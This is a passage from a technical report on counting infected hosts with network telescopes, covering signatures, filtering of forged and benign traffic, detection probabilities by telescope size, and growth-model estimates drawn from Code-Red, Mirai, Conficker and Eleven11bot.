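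The test reaches only machines that accept connections on port 445, so it suited administrators checking their own networks better than outsiders counting infections behind firewalls and NATs. The Honeynet Project's *Conficker.A going down?* (2009) recommended a web page as a more reliable check. The page tried to load content from security companies' sites, which Conficker blocked, so missing content revealed the infection. This check works behind firewalls, but somebody has to open the page on each machine.

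Researchers had read the code of Code-Red, Mirai and Conficker, so they could explain why an infected host would show the signature used to identify it and a healthy host would not. The people who counted Eleven11bot in 2025 relied on a signature that was not backed by this kind of code analysis.

### The Eleven11bot estimates

In late February 2025, Nokia's Deepfield team, which tracks attack traffic for network operators, reported a botnet that was flooding telecom and gaming companies with traffic. The team put its size at more than 30,000 devices, mostly security cameras and video recorders. Within days the Shadowserver Foundation published a count of about 86,400.

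Shadowserver's *Compromised IoT Report* (2025) describes the signature behind that count. Scanners connected to port 17000 and looked for a reply that began with "head" and ended with "1111". On 5 March, GreyNoise (2025), a company whose sensors record internet scanning, pointed out that this reply comes from a remote-management protocol unrelated to the malware. The protocol is part of the chip maker HiSilicon's software kit, which is used in devices sold under many brands. The signature therefore matched healthy HiSilicon devices as readily as infected ones. Shadowserver acknowledged that the reply might be normal behaviour and suspended its reports. Testing one uninfected recorder with the same software would probably have exposed the mistake.

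GreyNoise estimated that the real number was probably below 5,000, but its evidence was also thin. Censys had supplied 1,400 addresses of devices that resembled those in Nokia's report. GreyNoise had seen 1,042 of them scanning or attacking in the previous 30 days, and classified only 305 as malicious. Censys had selected the addresses by configuration and banners, so they were not a random sample of the 86,400, and neither figure could be scaled up to a total. According to Cybersecurity Dive, GreyNoise based its estimate partly on a 2024 security advisory about one brand of recorder software and on figures for deployed hardware, and conceded that the true total could be higher.

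Nokia stood by its estimate of 30,000, which it had based on attack data. According to TechSpot, Nokia researcher Jérôme Meyer said that repeated attacks came from the same 20,000 to 30,000 addresses, and that Shadowserver had mistaken information identifying a device for a sign of compromise. Addresses seen in attacks are stronger evidence than a banner, provided that the attackers have not forged them. Many botnets descended from Mirai cannot forge addresses, according to NETSCOUT's *161 Days of Eleven11*.

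Later evidence pointed to a larger botnet than GreyNoise had estimated. NETSCOUT found that Eleven11bot shared control servers with RapperBot, a botnet known since 2021, and estimated its peak size in the mid five digits. The Chinese research group XLab had registered some of RapperBot's unused control domains as a sinkhole, and the number of bot addresses contacting them peaked at over 50,000 in one month (*Botnets Never Die*). In August 2025 American prosecutors charged a man with running RapperBot, which they also called the "Eleven Eleven Botnet", and alleged that it regularly attacked with 65,000 to 95,000 devices (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, *Oregon man charged with administering "Rapper Bot" DDoS-for-hire Botnet*). Nokia's figure rose to roughly 100,000 compromised video recorders in *One year later* (2026).

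These figures cover different months, and some count addresses while others count devices, so they do not establish how many hosts were infected in early March 2025. GreyNoise was right about the signature but probably wrong about the size, because its estimate centred on one brand of recorder. XLab lists eleven infection routes, including weak Telnet passwords and flaws in routers, storage devices and other brands of recorder. Shadowserver's 86,400 falls inside the prosecutors' range, but that does not validate the method, because the count could have risen by 50,000 with no new infections if owners had connected another 50,000 HiSilicon cameras to the internet.

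Even when the signature is reliable, a match may point to the wrong device. Shadowserver warns network owners that the infected device may be another one behind the same firewall or NAT.

### Forged addresses and backscatter

Some worms, such as the second version of Code-Red, have no distinctive mark in their first packet, so analysts have to remove other known kinds of traffic and count the sources that remain.

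Some of the traffic that reaches a telescope is backscatter. An attacker can try to overwhelm a server by flooding it with SYNs that have random forged source addresses. The server replies to those addresses, and some of the replies land in telescopes. These replies come from the victim of the attack, which need not be infected.

Most backscatter is easy to remove using TCP flags, the bits in a packet's header that mark it as a SYN, an ACK and so on. A victim replies with a SYN-ACK or a refusal, while a host looking for new targets sends a SYN. In a month of traffic at the Delft telescope, Ali counted 10 billion packets with only the SYN flag and 99 million SYN-ACKs. Another 12.9 million packets combined the SYN flag with two congestion-control flags, which ordinary computers can legitimately set when they open a connection, so a filter that requires the SYN flag alone can lose real probes.

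Flags do not help if an attacker floods an address inside the monitored block with SYNs from a huge number of forged source addresses. A simple count would treat each one as an infected host. For this reason, Moore and colleagues counted a source as infected with Code-Red only after it had sent SYNs to port 80 on at least two different unused addresses.

The need for a second packet removes most forged sources, because a random address rarely comes up twice. If an attacker draws *k* addresses at random from all of IPv4, the number that appear more than once is approximately

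*k*² / (2 × 2^32)

A flood of a million packets with forged source addresses would create nearly a million false hosts under a one-packet rule, but only about 116 under a two-packet rule. With 100 million packets, about 1.1 million forged addresses would repeat and so pass the two-packet rule. Requiring two different destinations removes those as well, as long as the attacker is flooding a single address. An infected host that picks targets at random will almost always pass, because its second probe to the telescope is very unlikely to hit the same address as its first. However, it will be counted later, since it must reach the telescope twice.

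A worm that spreads over TCP has to probe from a real source address, or it would never receive the reply. A sensor that answers incoming SYNs can check whether the address is real. To complete the connection, the caller must acknowledge a number in the sensor's SYN-ACK, which a sender with a forged address normally does not receive. A telescope sends no replies, so it cannot apply this test. GreyNoise classified 96% of the 1,042 Eleven11bot addresses as impossible to forge.

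### Benign scanners

Research scanners also pass the flag test and the two-address rule, because they send SYNs from real addresses to many destinations. Telescopes receive probes from scanning companies such as Censys, and from Shadowserver itself. ZMap by default writes the number 54321 into a field of every packet, and Ali found that value in 40% of the packets that lacked the Mirai signature. The value identifies the tool but not the sender's purpose, because criminals can use ZMap too. It is safer to exclude the addresses of scanners that identify themselves, which the rules of conduct for researchers require them to do.

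Rules based on behaviour can easily select the wrong hosts. Ismail, Dyer and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic*, flagged a source as a potential scanner if it contacted five or more ports. That rule suits their aim of describing scanning in general, but as a test for infection it would wrongly include Censys and miss the original Mirai, which probed only ports 23 and 2323.

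Large scanners distort packet totals much more than counts of sources. In ten days of data from the Merit telescope, Ismail and colleagues found that the busiest 1% of source addresses sent 81% of the packets. At Delft, 46% of source addresses sent at least one packet with Mirai's signature, but those packets made up only 1.5% of the traffic, so judging the infection by its share of packets would have made it seem trivial.

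The remaining unrelated sources matter more when the outbreak is small. At the upper rate of 600 hosts every two hours, the background traffic before Code-Red would have added at most 7,200 hosts a day. That is 2% of the 359,000 addresses that Moore and colleagues counted on 19 July, but it would more than double the count for a worm that had infected 5,000 hosts.

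## Listening with a network telescope

Mirai put a signature in every probe it sent, but a telescope could record it only when a probe reached one of the telescope's addresses. The share of infected hosts that a telescope detects depends on how many addresses it monitors, how fast the hosts probe, how long the recording lasts and how the malware chooses its targets.

### The chance of detecting one host

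In *Network Telescopes* (2004), Moore, Shannon and colleagues calculated this share for hosts that pick each target uniformly at random from all IPv4 addresses. Let *p* be the fraction of all addresses that the telescope monitors, *r* the number of probes a host sends per second, and *T* the recording time in seconds.

1. A single probe lands in the telescope with probability *p* and misses it with probability 1 − *p*.
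2. The host sends *rT* probes during the recording. It picks each target independently, so the chance that they all miss is (1 − *p*)^(*rT*).
3. The chance that at least one arrives is whatever remains:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*rT*)

Rearranging gives the time needed for a chosen probability *P*:

*T* = ln(1 − *P*) / (*r* × ln(1 − *p*)) ≈ −ln(1 − *P*) / (*rp*)

The approximation holds when *p* is small, as it is for every real telescope. Because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, the time needed for a 95% chance is about 3/(*rp*).

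If a host sends 10 probes per second, slightly faster than a typical Code-Red infection, a /8 telescope (*p* = 1/256) receives one every 25.6 seconds on average and has a 95% chance of receiving at least one within 77 seconds. The table gives the same calculation for other block sizes and for three working telescopes. Of these, the University of California San Diego (UCSD) hosts the largest, Merit runs the one that recorded Mirai, and SURF, the Dutch research and education network, runs the smallest.

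| Telescope | Addresses monitored | Average wait for the first packet | Wait for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full /8 | 16.8 million | 26 seconds | 1.3 minutes |
| UCSD in 2025 | 10.9 million | 39 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Merit in 2025 | 476,000 | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
| SURF in 2025 | 66,300 | 1.8 hours | 5.4 hours |
| Full /16 | 65,536 | 1.8 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Full /24 | 256 | 19 days | 58 days |

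The average wait is a poor planning figure because a host has only a 63% chance of appearing within that time. The waits are also inversely proportional to the probing rate, so a host that sends one probe per second takes, on average, ten times as long to appear as one that sends ten. For a given telescope, the chance of seeing a host depends on the total number of probes the host sends. A host that sends ten and then stops has less than a 4% chance of reaching even a /8.

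Many infections end before a small telescope can detect them. Mirai, for example, disappears when the device reboots. A host that stays infected for one hour at 10 probes per second sends 36,000 probes. The chance that at least one of them reaches a given telescope is nearly 100% for UCSD's, 98% for Merit's, 43% for SURF's and 0.2% for a /24. If all infections lasted an hour, a cumulative count at SURF would miss more than half of the hosts, however many months it ran.

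Requiring a second packet, as the Code-Red researchers did to exclude forged sources, lengthens the wait. With *x* = *prT*, the expected number of packets, the chance of receiving at least two is approximately

1 − (1 + *x*)e^(−*x*)

This reaches 95% at *x* = 4.7 instead of 3.0, so the wait is 58% longer. It grows from 2 minutes to about 3 at UCSD, which hardly matters, but from 5.4 hours to 8.5 at SURF.

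A telescope also receives a host's first packet some time after the infection began. If the host sends 10 probes per second, an analyst with a /8 can be 99% confident that it started probing no more than two minutes before its first recorded packet. At SURF, the same confidence requires a margin of more than eight hours, so a small telescope's count lags well behind the true number during a fast outbreak. The same formula also gives an upper limit on how many infected hosts could be active when a telescope receives no packets.

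*T* includes only the time when the telescope was recording. Merit saves its traffic in hourly files, and *Merit Network Telescope* (Ismail, Hammad and colleagues, 2025) reports that 28,549 of them are missing between October 2005 and June 2025, about one hour in six. More than half of the gaps fell between 2011 and 2014. Some occurred because surges of traffic overwhelmed the recording system, and a large outbreak could cause such a surge.

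### What a larger telescope adds

Telescopes have been shrinking because IPv4 addresses are scarce and valuable. Merit's telescope originally covered a /8, but its operators cut it to 1,856 /24 blocks in 2018. The owner of the block that UCSD's telescope monitors has assigned parts of it to other uses and sold a quarter.

Degen, Kempen and colleagues (2026) repeated a 2015 study in *Through a Smaller Lens* to examine how much this matters. By then, UCSD's telescope had lost 34% of its addresses and Merit's had lost 96%. By the formula above, UCSD's loss adds less than a minute to the time needed for a 95% chance of detecting a host that sends 10 probes per second, while Merit's increases that time from about 2 minutes to 45.

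The researchers recorded traffic at UCSD, Merit and SURF from 5 to 11 April 2025. The full week was too much data for most of their analyses, so they picked one random hour from each day and used the same seven hours for all three telescopes. They counted the source addresses that appeared in blocks of different sizes, from /24 up to /16. They did not try to separate infected hosts from research scanners or backscatter.

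Larger blocks received traffic from more sources, but the number of sources grew much more slowly than the block size. At SURF, a typical /24 received packets from about 7,300 source addresses in an hour and the /16 from about 79,000. A block with 256 times as many addresses therefore received packets from only about 11 times as many sources. The results for Merit were almost identical.

This finding does not apply to a slow worm. Fast scanners reach even a small block within the hour, so enlarging the block mainly adds slower sources. A host that sends 10 random probes per second has a 0.2% chance of reaching a given /24 in an hour and a 42% chance of reaching a given /16, which is almost 200 times higher. The number of such hosts detected grows nearly in proportion to the telescope's size until the telescope detects most of them.

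A longer recording can partly make up for a smaller telescope. To receive traffic from a tenth of the internet's autonomous systems, which are networks under a single operator, the UCSD telescope needed 5 minutes, Merit 2 hours and SURF 12 hours. However, a longer recording also gives hosts more time to change address and be counted twice.

A longer recording also collects more forged source addresses. In the week's data from UCSD, Degen and colleagues found and removed two bursts of forged traffic, in which the number of source addresses peaked at 79 and 18 times its usual level. Neither burst fell within the seven sampled hours, but either one would have greatly inflated a simple count of the week's addresses.

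The researchers also checked whether the three telescopes receive traffic from the same sources. For a fair comparison, they took one /16 from each and compared the source addresses recorded in the same hour. Between 35.1% and 39.4% of all sources appeared in all three blocks. They concluded that many sources probe the address space indiscriminately.

The other 60% or so may still have been probing at random. The researchers calculated that a host probing at random must send at least 74 probes per second to have a 95% chance of reaching all three blocks within an hour. At 10 probes per second, it has a 42% chance of reaching each block and a 7.6% chance (0.42 cubed) of reaching all three. Much of the mismatch could therefore come from slow hosts that missed one or two blocks by chance.

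### When targets are not random

The formula assumes that infected hosts choose addresses at random, without favouring or avoiding the telescope. When they don't, the formula still works if *p* is redefined as the chance that one probe from a given program on a given host lands in the telescope. According to Moore and colleagues, biased targeting makes a telescope's measurements look as if they came from a larger or smaller one.

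Code Red II, an August 2001 worm that used the same Windows flaw as Code-Red but was otherwise unrelated to it, mostly probed addresses near the infected host's own. It chose a random address from the host's /16 with probability 3/8, from its /8 with probability 1/2, and from the whole internet with probability 1/8 (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, 2002). So only one probe in eight was random across the whole internet, as the formula requires.

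Suppose that a /16 telescope is watching for this worm and that each infected host sends 10 probes per second.

- For a host in a different /8, only the whole-internet probes can arrive. The chance per probe is 1/8 × 1/65,536, the same as for a /19 telescope under random probing. The 95% wait is 1.8 days.
- For a host in the telescope's own /8 but a different /16, half of all probes fall somewhere in that /8, and 1/256 of those hit the telescope. The chance per probe is about 1/512, the same as for a /9. The 95% wait is 2.6 minutes.

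The same telescope would thus detect nearby hosts about a thousand times faster than distant ones. An analyst who assumed random probing would miss many distant hosts and might wrongly conclude that the outbreak was concentrated in the telescope's own part of the internet.

Conficker's bias probably came from a bug in the worm's random number generator. According to CAIDA's *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*, the bug left two of the 32 address bits fixed, so the worm's random probes could reach only a quarter of all addresses. CAIDA, the research group that operates the telescope, published a sample of one host's probes in which the second and fourth numbers of every target address are below 128, as would happen if the first bit of each number were stuck at zero.

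If those were the fixed bits, the effect would depend on the telescope's size and position. Within a full /8, Conficker could reach only a quarter of the addresses but would probe each of them four times as often, so the total would be unchanged. A /16 whose second number is below 128 would receive twice its normal share of random probes, as many as a /15 normally would. A /16 whose second number is 128 or more would receive no random probes from Conficker, even with millions of hosts infected. The worm also scanned its local network and addresses near its recent victims, but those probes would reach a telescope only if it was close by.

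Correcting for a bias in how a scanning program picks addresses usually requires the program's code. Moore and colleagues point out that scanning only part of the address space looks the same, from inside that part, as scanning all of it at a higher rate. For example, a worm that skips the reserved blocks chooses from 3.7 billion addresses instead of 4.3 billion, so every telescope receives as many probes as if it were 16% larger.

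Target lists are a more serious problem, because they can reduce *p* to zero. Staniford and colleagues warned in 2002 that an attacker could gather the addresses of 10,000 to 50,000 potentially vulnerable machines before releasing a worm, and have it infect those first. Unused addresses answer no probes, so they would not appear on the list. A telescope would receive nothing until the worm finished the list and began to probe at random, and by then the worm could have infected thousands of hosts.

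Scanners already show some preference for addresses where their operators expect to find machines. *Cloud Watching* (Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues, 2023) found that scanners avoid networks without real services and addresses that contain the number 255, which networks often reserve for messages to every machine at once. Avoiding 255 has only a small effect on counts. At UCSD, Degen and colleagues found that addresses ending in 255 attracted 4% to 11% fewer sources than others.

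Wagner, Ranadive and colleagues (2023), in *How to Operate a Meta-Telescope in your Spare Time*, note that large telescopes become well known and that scanners and attackers often put them on lists of addresses to skip. This could explain why UCSD's blocks received traffic from at least 20% fewer sources than blocks of the same size at Merit and SURF. If a botnet's program skips a telescope's block, neither a longer recording nor any calculation based on the packets that do arrive can recover the missing hosts.

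### Spreading a telescope across networks

An operator can guard against some of these biases by dividing the telescope among many networks. If a host probes at random, only the total number of monitored addresses matters, not whether they are adjacent. If a program favors nearby addresses, scattered blocks will be near some infected hosts and far from others, so comparing the blocks' traffic can expose the bias. Moore and colleagues recommended this design but warned that the sites' clocks must agree and that some sites will lose more packets than others.

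The Internet Motion Sensor, an early network telescope, covered 17 million addresses in 60 blocks on three continents. *Practical Darknet Measurement* (Bailey, Cooke and colleagues, 2006) reports that its blocks received from 10 to more than 10,000 packets per address per day. The busiest were mostly small blocks inside networks with live hosts. The researchers thought the likely causes were worms and misconfigured programs that favour nearby addresses, and attackers who target ranges known to contain vulnerable machines.

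Few organisations can now spare that many addresses. Wagner and colleagues did not need to own any because they worked with 14 internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another. They looked for /24 blocks that appeared to send no traffic and treated packets addressed to those blocks as telescope data. In one day they identified more than 350,000 such blocks in over 7,000 networks, or roughly 90 million addresses.

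That is eight times the size of UCSD's telescope, but the formula doesn't apply directly here. The exchange points record only a sample of the packets that pass through them, so the chance of recording a given host's probe depends on the route its traffic takes, and nobody knows *p* for most hosts. The method works much better for comparing what different regions receive than for estimating how many hosts are infected.

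Researchers can also rent addresses from cloud companies. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (Kempen, Mok and colleagues, 2026) used 336 silent virtual machines, rented from five providers in April 2025 for about $1,400. With only 336 addresses, it takes 44 days to have a 95% chance of receiving a packet from a host that sends 10 random probes per second. But the rented addresses received packets from an average of 46 sources per address per hour, compared with about 1 at SURF and 0.09 at UCSD. Part of this traffic was probably meant for previous tenants. Traffic fell from about 1,000 packets per address per day to under 800 during the study.

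Kempen and colleagues identified 941,000 scanners across the cloud addresses, UCSD and SURF, and only 0.6% of them appeared at all three. Degen and colleagues found 35% to 39%, but the two studies counted different things. Degen and colleagues included any source that sent a packet to three blocks of equal size. Kempen and colleagues included a source only if, within 15 minutes, it probed enough different addresses, ports or combinations of the two. The minimum number of addresses was 25 at UCSD, 15 at SURF and 10 in the cloud.

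These thresholds are much harder to meet at a small telescope. A host that probes a single port at random addresses needs to send about 11 probes per second to reach 25 of UCSD's addresses in 15 minutes. It needs about 1,100 per second to qualify at SURF and 142,000 in the cloud. The lists of scanners would therefore overlap little even if every scanner probed the whole internet at random.

The same study offers better evidence of selective targeting in the roughly 97,000 sources that qualified as scanners only at SURF. Fewer than 1% of their scans tried many ports on a few addresses. A source probing at random, fast enough to reach 15 of SURF's addresses in 15 minutes, would have reached more than 2,000 of UCSD's in that time, far above the minimum of 25 needed to qualify there. Most of these sources must therefore have skipped UCSD or concentrated on ranges that include SURF. Scanners also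 targeted cloud addresses selectively, and some probed every provider except Amazon. Scanners found only in the cloud most often tried ports for encrypted web traffic, while those found only at UCSD or SURF favoured Telnet, the service that Mirai attacks.

A few hundred cloud addresses are a poor substitute for a large telescope for counting a Mirai-like botnet. They are more useful for studying attackers who target cloud servers and never probe addresses at random.

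### Telescopes that reply

A silent telescope never sends a SYN-ACK, so the connecting host never gets as far as sending data. The SYN shows the destination port but usually not the purpose of the connection. Unless the scanning program marks its SYNs, as Mirai does, an attempt to break into a web server looks the same as a harmless survey of web servers.

Some telescopes answer the connection attempts they receive, and Bailey and colleagues describe a range of designs for doing so. The simplest sends a SYN-ACK and records the first data that arrives. A more elaborate one imitates a particular service, and the most elaborate passes the connection to a real machine set up as a decoy. Each step reveals more about the sender but requires more resources per address, so operators have to choose between watching many addresses superficially and a few in depth.

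Even the simplest kind of reply can add to what a telescope records, as the React2Shell flaw shows. The flaw affected React Server Components, a widely used set of tools for building websites, and let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. The maintainers announced it on 3 December 2025. In *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026) then searched a month of data from two telescopes in separate locations, one monitoring 511 addresses and the other 124. Both telescopes answered every SYN and recorded the packets that followed for five seconds.

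The researchers counted a connection as an attack only if its data contained three pieces of text that occur together in attempts to exploit this flaw but not in normal React traffic. The first match arrived on 5 December, two days after the announcement, and the same source reached the second telescope about five minutes later. They found no matches before that date, which suggests the signature rarely matches anything else. A silent telescope would have recorded the SYNs from these attackers but could not have separated them from the many other scans of the same web ports.

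In December, the larger telescope recorded attacks from 735 source addresses and the smaller one from 584. All but 43 of those 584 also appeared at the larger telescope. Daily activity at the two sites rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.87 after excluding three days when the smaller telescope lost data and three when a single source sent an extreme amount of traffic.

The agreement shows that both telescopes recorded the same campaign, but both were small enough to miss the same slow attackers, so it does not show that they detected most of them. A host sending 10 random probes per second would need 29 days to have a 95% chance of reaching a telescope with 511 addresses. The typical source in the study reached 32 of the 511 addresses, which would require a random prober to send about 100 probes per second all month. The 735 source addresses therefore mostly represent fast or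 selective scanners. They are also not a count of servers compromised through the flaw, since an attacker can send such probes from rented machines.

Replying can also change the traffic. Bailey and colleagues found that /24 sensors that answered some connections received 1.1 to 16 times as much traffic as nearby silent ones. Packet totals from the two kinds of telescope are therefore not comparable, and an estimate of a host's probing rate should use only its first SYN to each address, to exclude packets that the reply provoked.

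### What IPv6 telescopes attract

The detection formula is of little use in IPv6. A large provider's block, a /32, covers 1/2^32 of the 128-bit address space, the same fraction as a single address in IPv4. A host sending 10 random probes per second would take more than 13 years on average to reach it, and a worm that probed this way would almost never find a machine.

Since IPv6 scanners rely on lists instead, a telescope receives their traffic only if its addresses are on those lists. In *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics*, Tanveer, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested ways to get addresses listed, using an unused part of an Asian provider's /32 between July 2023 and April 2024. They announced routes to selected blocks through BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. For some of these blocks, they also registered domain names, obtained the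 certificates that secure websites use, or had addresses added to a public hitlist.

Blocks with these signs of activity received about a thousand times as much unsolicited traffic as before. In one block that already had a route and domain names, traffic rose tenfold after its addresses entered the hitlist, and tenfold again when the researchers obtained certificates. When they withdrew the routes to two other blocks, traffic to those blocks became negligible within hours. In *A Detailed Measurement View on IPv6 Scanners*, Egloff, Hiesgen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in eleven months of data from four telescopes, with scanners quickly noticing newly announced blocks but ignoring silent parts of larger ones.

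Little of this traffic resembled the probes of a spreading worm. Over 90% of the packets that Tanveer and colleagues recorded were pings, which only test whether an address is in use. About 80% came from two networks, Amazon's and a Chinese academic network. Counting source addresses would be especially misleading, because some scanners spread their source addresses over a block as large as a /30, which contains 2^98 addresses. An IPv6 telescope can show which public lists scanners use and how quickly they react to changes, but estimating the number of infected hosts from its records would require *p*, which is unknown.

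## Estimating the number infected from telescope traffic

A telescope misses infected hosts whose probes have not yet reached it, so analysts have to estimate how many are missing. Researchers developed most of the methods by studying three fast worms: Code-Red in 2001, Slammer in 2003 and Witty in 2004.

### Code-Red on 19 July 2001

The random-seed version of Code-Red began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July and stopped at midnight, when its code switched from infecting hosts to attacking the White House website. In those 14 hours Moore and colleagues recorded more than 359,000 infected IP addresses, using their two-address rule. They merged three sets of records:

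- packet headers from the /8 telescope, which ended at 16:30 UTC because a campus router began to block the worm's traffic to relieve congestion
- sampled traffic summaries from that router, which covered the whole day
- records from two /16 blocks elsewhere, from 10:00 UTC until 07:00 the next morning

The researchers called their count a lower bound on the number of hosts infected at any given time, because they had only a sample of the worm's probes. The sample was much thinner in the evening. They measured about 11 probes per second from each host. At that rate, the full /8 has a 95% chance of receiving two probes from a host within two minutes, but the two /16s together need almost four hours to reach the same chance. After 16:30, the researchers therefore depended on the router's sampled summaries to detect newly infected hosts quickly.

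The count also missed hosts on private networks. The team found 390 infected addresses from a block reserved for such networks, and took this as a sign that the worm had infected many more internal machines. Address reassignment, however, inflates a count. The effect was large over the weeks of the August outbreak and is smaller over 14 hours, but it means that 359,000 is not strictly a minimum number of machines.

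New infections peaked at about 2,000 a minute. Nobody knows how long that rate lasted, because the peak came just as the packet headers ended. The spike of 7,700 new hosts in one minute on the team's graph is an artifact of a gap in the router data between 16:51 and 17:21. All the hosts infected during the gap appeared at once when recording resumed.

### The growth model

Staniford and colleagues used the Code-Red data to develop a mathematical model of the worm's spread. It is the susceptible-infected model from epidemiology, in which every host is either vulnerable or infected and never recovers. Its terms are:

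- *N*, the number of vulnerable hosts before the outbreak
- *I*(*t*), the number infected at time *t*
- *β*, the contact rate, which is how many of the *N* hosts one infected host probes per unit of time
- *T*, the time at which half of the *N* hosts are infected

An infected host sends *r* probes per second, and each has a chance of *N*/2^32 of reaching one of the *N* hosts, so

*β* = *rN* / 2^32

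Only a share (*N* − *I*)/*N* of those contacts reach hosts that are still uninfected. The number infected therefore grows at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *βI*(*N* − *I*)/*N*

and the solution is an S-shaped curve:

*I*(*t*) = *N* / (1 + e^(−*β*(*t* − *T*)))

At first almost every contact reaches an uninfected host, so the number infected doubles every ln(2)/*β*. Growth slows once most contacts reach hosts that already have the worm. With 360,000 vulnerable hosts and 358 probes per minute from each infected one, *β* is 0.03 per minute. The number infected then doubles every 23 minutes, and a worm that starts on one host takes about seven hours to infect half of the population.

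Moore and colleagues found that the model fitted the 19 July data reasonably well. It overshot towards the end because the worm stopped at midnight and some owners had already repaired or disconnected their machines.

### Why packet totals give only *rN*

All the infected hosts together send *rI*(*t*) probes per second, and a telescope receives a fraction *p* of them. In *Network Telescopes*, Moore and colleagues added these up over a period from *t*₁ to *t*₂ and got

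packets = 2^32 × *p* × ln[(1 + e^(*β*(*t*₂ − *T*))) / (1 + e^(*β*(*t*₁ − *T*)))]

In this formula, *r* and *N* appear only as a product, inside *β*. Packet totals can therefore determine *rN* but not *r* or *N* separately. A worm with 360,000 vulnerable hosts that each send 10 probes per second produces the same totals, minute by minute, as one with 36,000 hosts that each send 100.

Packet totals have the advantage of working on small telescopes, because the probes of all infected hosts add up. In simulations by Moore and colleagues, fitting the model to packet totals gave good results even with a /24, while fitting it to the number of hosts recorded worked only down to a /17. The simulated data were clean, however, and the group's first attempts to fit host counts from real worms went much worse.

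An independent measurement of *r* settles the matter, since

*N* = 2^32 × *β* / *r*

A large telescope can measure *r* by itself. At 10 probes per second, a /8 receives about 141 packets an hour from each host, enough to estimate that host's rate to within about 17%. A /16 receives far too few packets for this. *The Monitoring and Early Detection of Internet Worms* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2005) proposed placing monitors at the exits of ordinary networks, where they would record most probes from any infected host inside. In one simulation of Code-Red, the estimate of *β* had settled by the time the worm had infected 0.3% of the vulnerable hosts. Combined with a measured *r*, this would give a forecast of *N* while nearly all the vulnerable hosts were still uninfected.

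The accuracy of the forecast depends on *r*, and the published values for Code-Red differ by a factor of two. Moore and colleagues reported about 11 probes per second in their Code-Red study and 5 to 10 in their later work on telescopes. If *β* is 0.03 per minute, 5 probes per second implies about 430,000 vulnerable hosts, and 11 implies only 195,000, little more than half the number of addresses recorded. The figure of 358 probes per minute, or about 6 per second, is not independent evidence, because Zou and colleagues calculated it from the model after setting *N* to 360,000. Repeated packets may explain part of the mismatch. A host usually resends a SYN that gets no answer, so it can send 11 packets per second while trying far fewer than 11 new addresses, and *r* should count only new addresses.

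### How a small telescope distorts the curve

Counting source addresses avoids the *rN* problem, but each host enters the count late. For hosts that probe at random, the delay averages 1/(*pr*) and varies widely from one host to the next. If *O*(*t*) is the number of hosts recorded so far, then

d*O*/d*t* = *pr*(*I*(*t*) − *O*(*t*))

The telescope detects hosts it has not yet recorded at a steady rate *pr*. When Moore and colleagues simulated an outbreak among 360,000 vulnerable hosts, each sending 10 probes per second once infected, the curve recorded by a /8 telescope matched the true curve. On a /16, the average delay of 1.8 hours is longer than the main part of the outbreak.

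While the outbreak is growing exponentially, the share of infected hosts that a telescope has recorded settles at a simple ratio. If the telescope monitors *m* addresses, the share is

*m* / (*m* + *N*)

While a worm is spreading exponentially, the fraction of infected hosts that a telescope has recorded doesn't depend on the probing rate, because faster probing speeds up detection and infection equally. With 360,000 vulnerable hosts, a /8 telescope will have recorded 98% of those infected, a /16 only 15% and a /24 less than 0.1%. The recorded number doubles as often as the true number during this phase, so researchers can measure the worm's growth rate even with a small telescope, though not how many hosts it has infected.

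Later in the outbreak, the recorded curve also differs in shape from the true one. In the same example, when half of the vulnerable hosts are infected, the /16 has recorded only 10% of them. It reaches 50% about 80 minutes later, when the worm has infected 98%. The true number takes an hour and a half to rise from 10% to 90%, while the recorded number takes more than four hours. Anyone who mistook the /16's curve for the true one would think there was still time to stop the worm when nearly all the vulnerable hosts were already infected.

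### Correcting for hosts not yet seen

*Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms* (Zou, Gao and colleagues, 2003) derives a correction that uses only the recorded count and the probing rate. It divides time into equal steps, where *C*[*t*] is the cumulative number of infected hosts recorded by step *t* and *h* is the number of probes each host sends per step.

1. At step *t* there are *I* infected hosts, of which *I* − *C*[*t*] have not yet reached the telescope.
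2. During the next step, each of those has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*h* of reaching it.
3. The expected new count is therefore *C*[*t*+1] = *C*[*t*] + (*I* − *C*[*t*]) × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*h*).
4. Solving for *I* gives the estimate:

*I* = (*C*[*t*+1] − (1 − *p*)^*h* × *C*[*t*]) / (1 − (1 − *p*)^*h*)

Suppose a /16 telescope has recorded 100,000 hosts, and an hour later it has recorded 130,000. At 10 probes per second, *h* is 36,000 per hour and (1 − *p*)^*h* is 0.577. The estimate is

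(130,000 − 0.577 × 100,000) / 0.423 ≈ 171,000

An unseen host has a 42.3% chance of appearing within the hour. If 30,000 appeared, there must have been about 71,000 unseen hosts at the start of the hour, in addition to the 100,000 already recorded.

The formula assumes that new infections during a step don't affect the count. In a fast outbreak, some of the 30,000 would have caught the worm during the hour, so the estimate for the start of the hour would be too high. Shorter steps reduce this error but magnify others. Each source wrongly counted as newly infected adds 2.4 hosts to the estimate with hourly steps but 110 with one-minute steps, because an unseen host has less than a 1% chance of appearing in any given minute. Sampling error also grows, from about 600 hosts either way to about 5,400. A /8 telescope largely avoids this trade-off, since most unseen hosts reach it within a minute.

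The correction also requires every host to probe at the same constant rate. If the true rate in the example were 5 probes per second instead of 10, the same two counts would imply 225,000 infected hosts. Zou and colleagues tested unequal rates by simulating Code-Red with two /16s and one-minute steps. The estimate followed the true number closely until the last phase of the outbreak, when it became too low because many of the unseen hosts were slow ones, with a lower chance of appearing than the formula assumes. When all the simulated hosts probed at the same rate, the error disappeared.

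The last assumption is that nobody repairs an infected host. A repaired host stays in the cumulative count, and *I* can never be lower than *C*[*t*], so the formula cannot show that an outbreak is shrinking. Hosts that change address also distort the estimate, because each new address looks like an infected host that the telescope had not yet seen. Moore and colleagues recognised that real outbreaks violate the assumptions about rates and repair but thought the method's advantages outweighed these problems. That seems fair for the first hours of a worm like Code-Red.

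### Slammer's uneven probing rates

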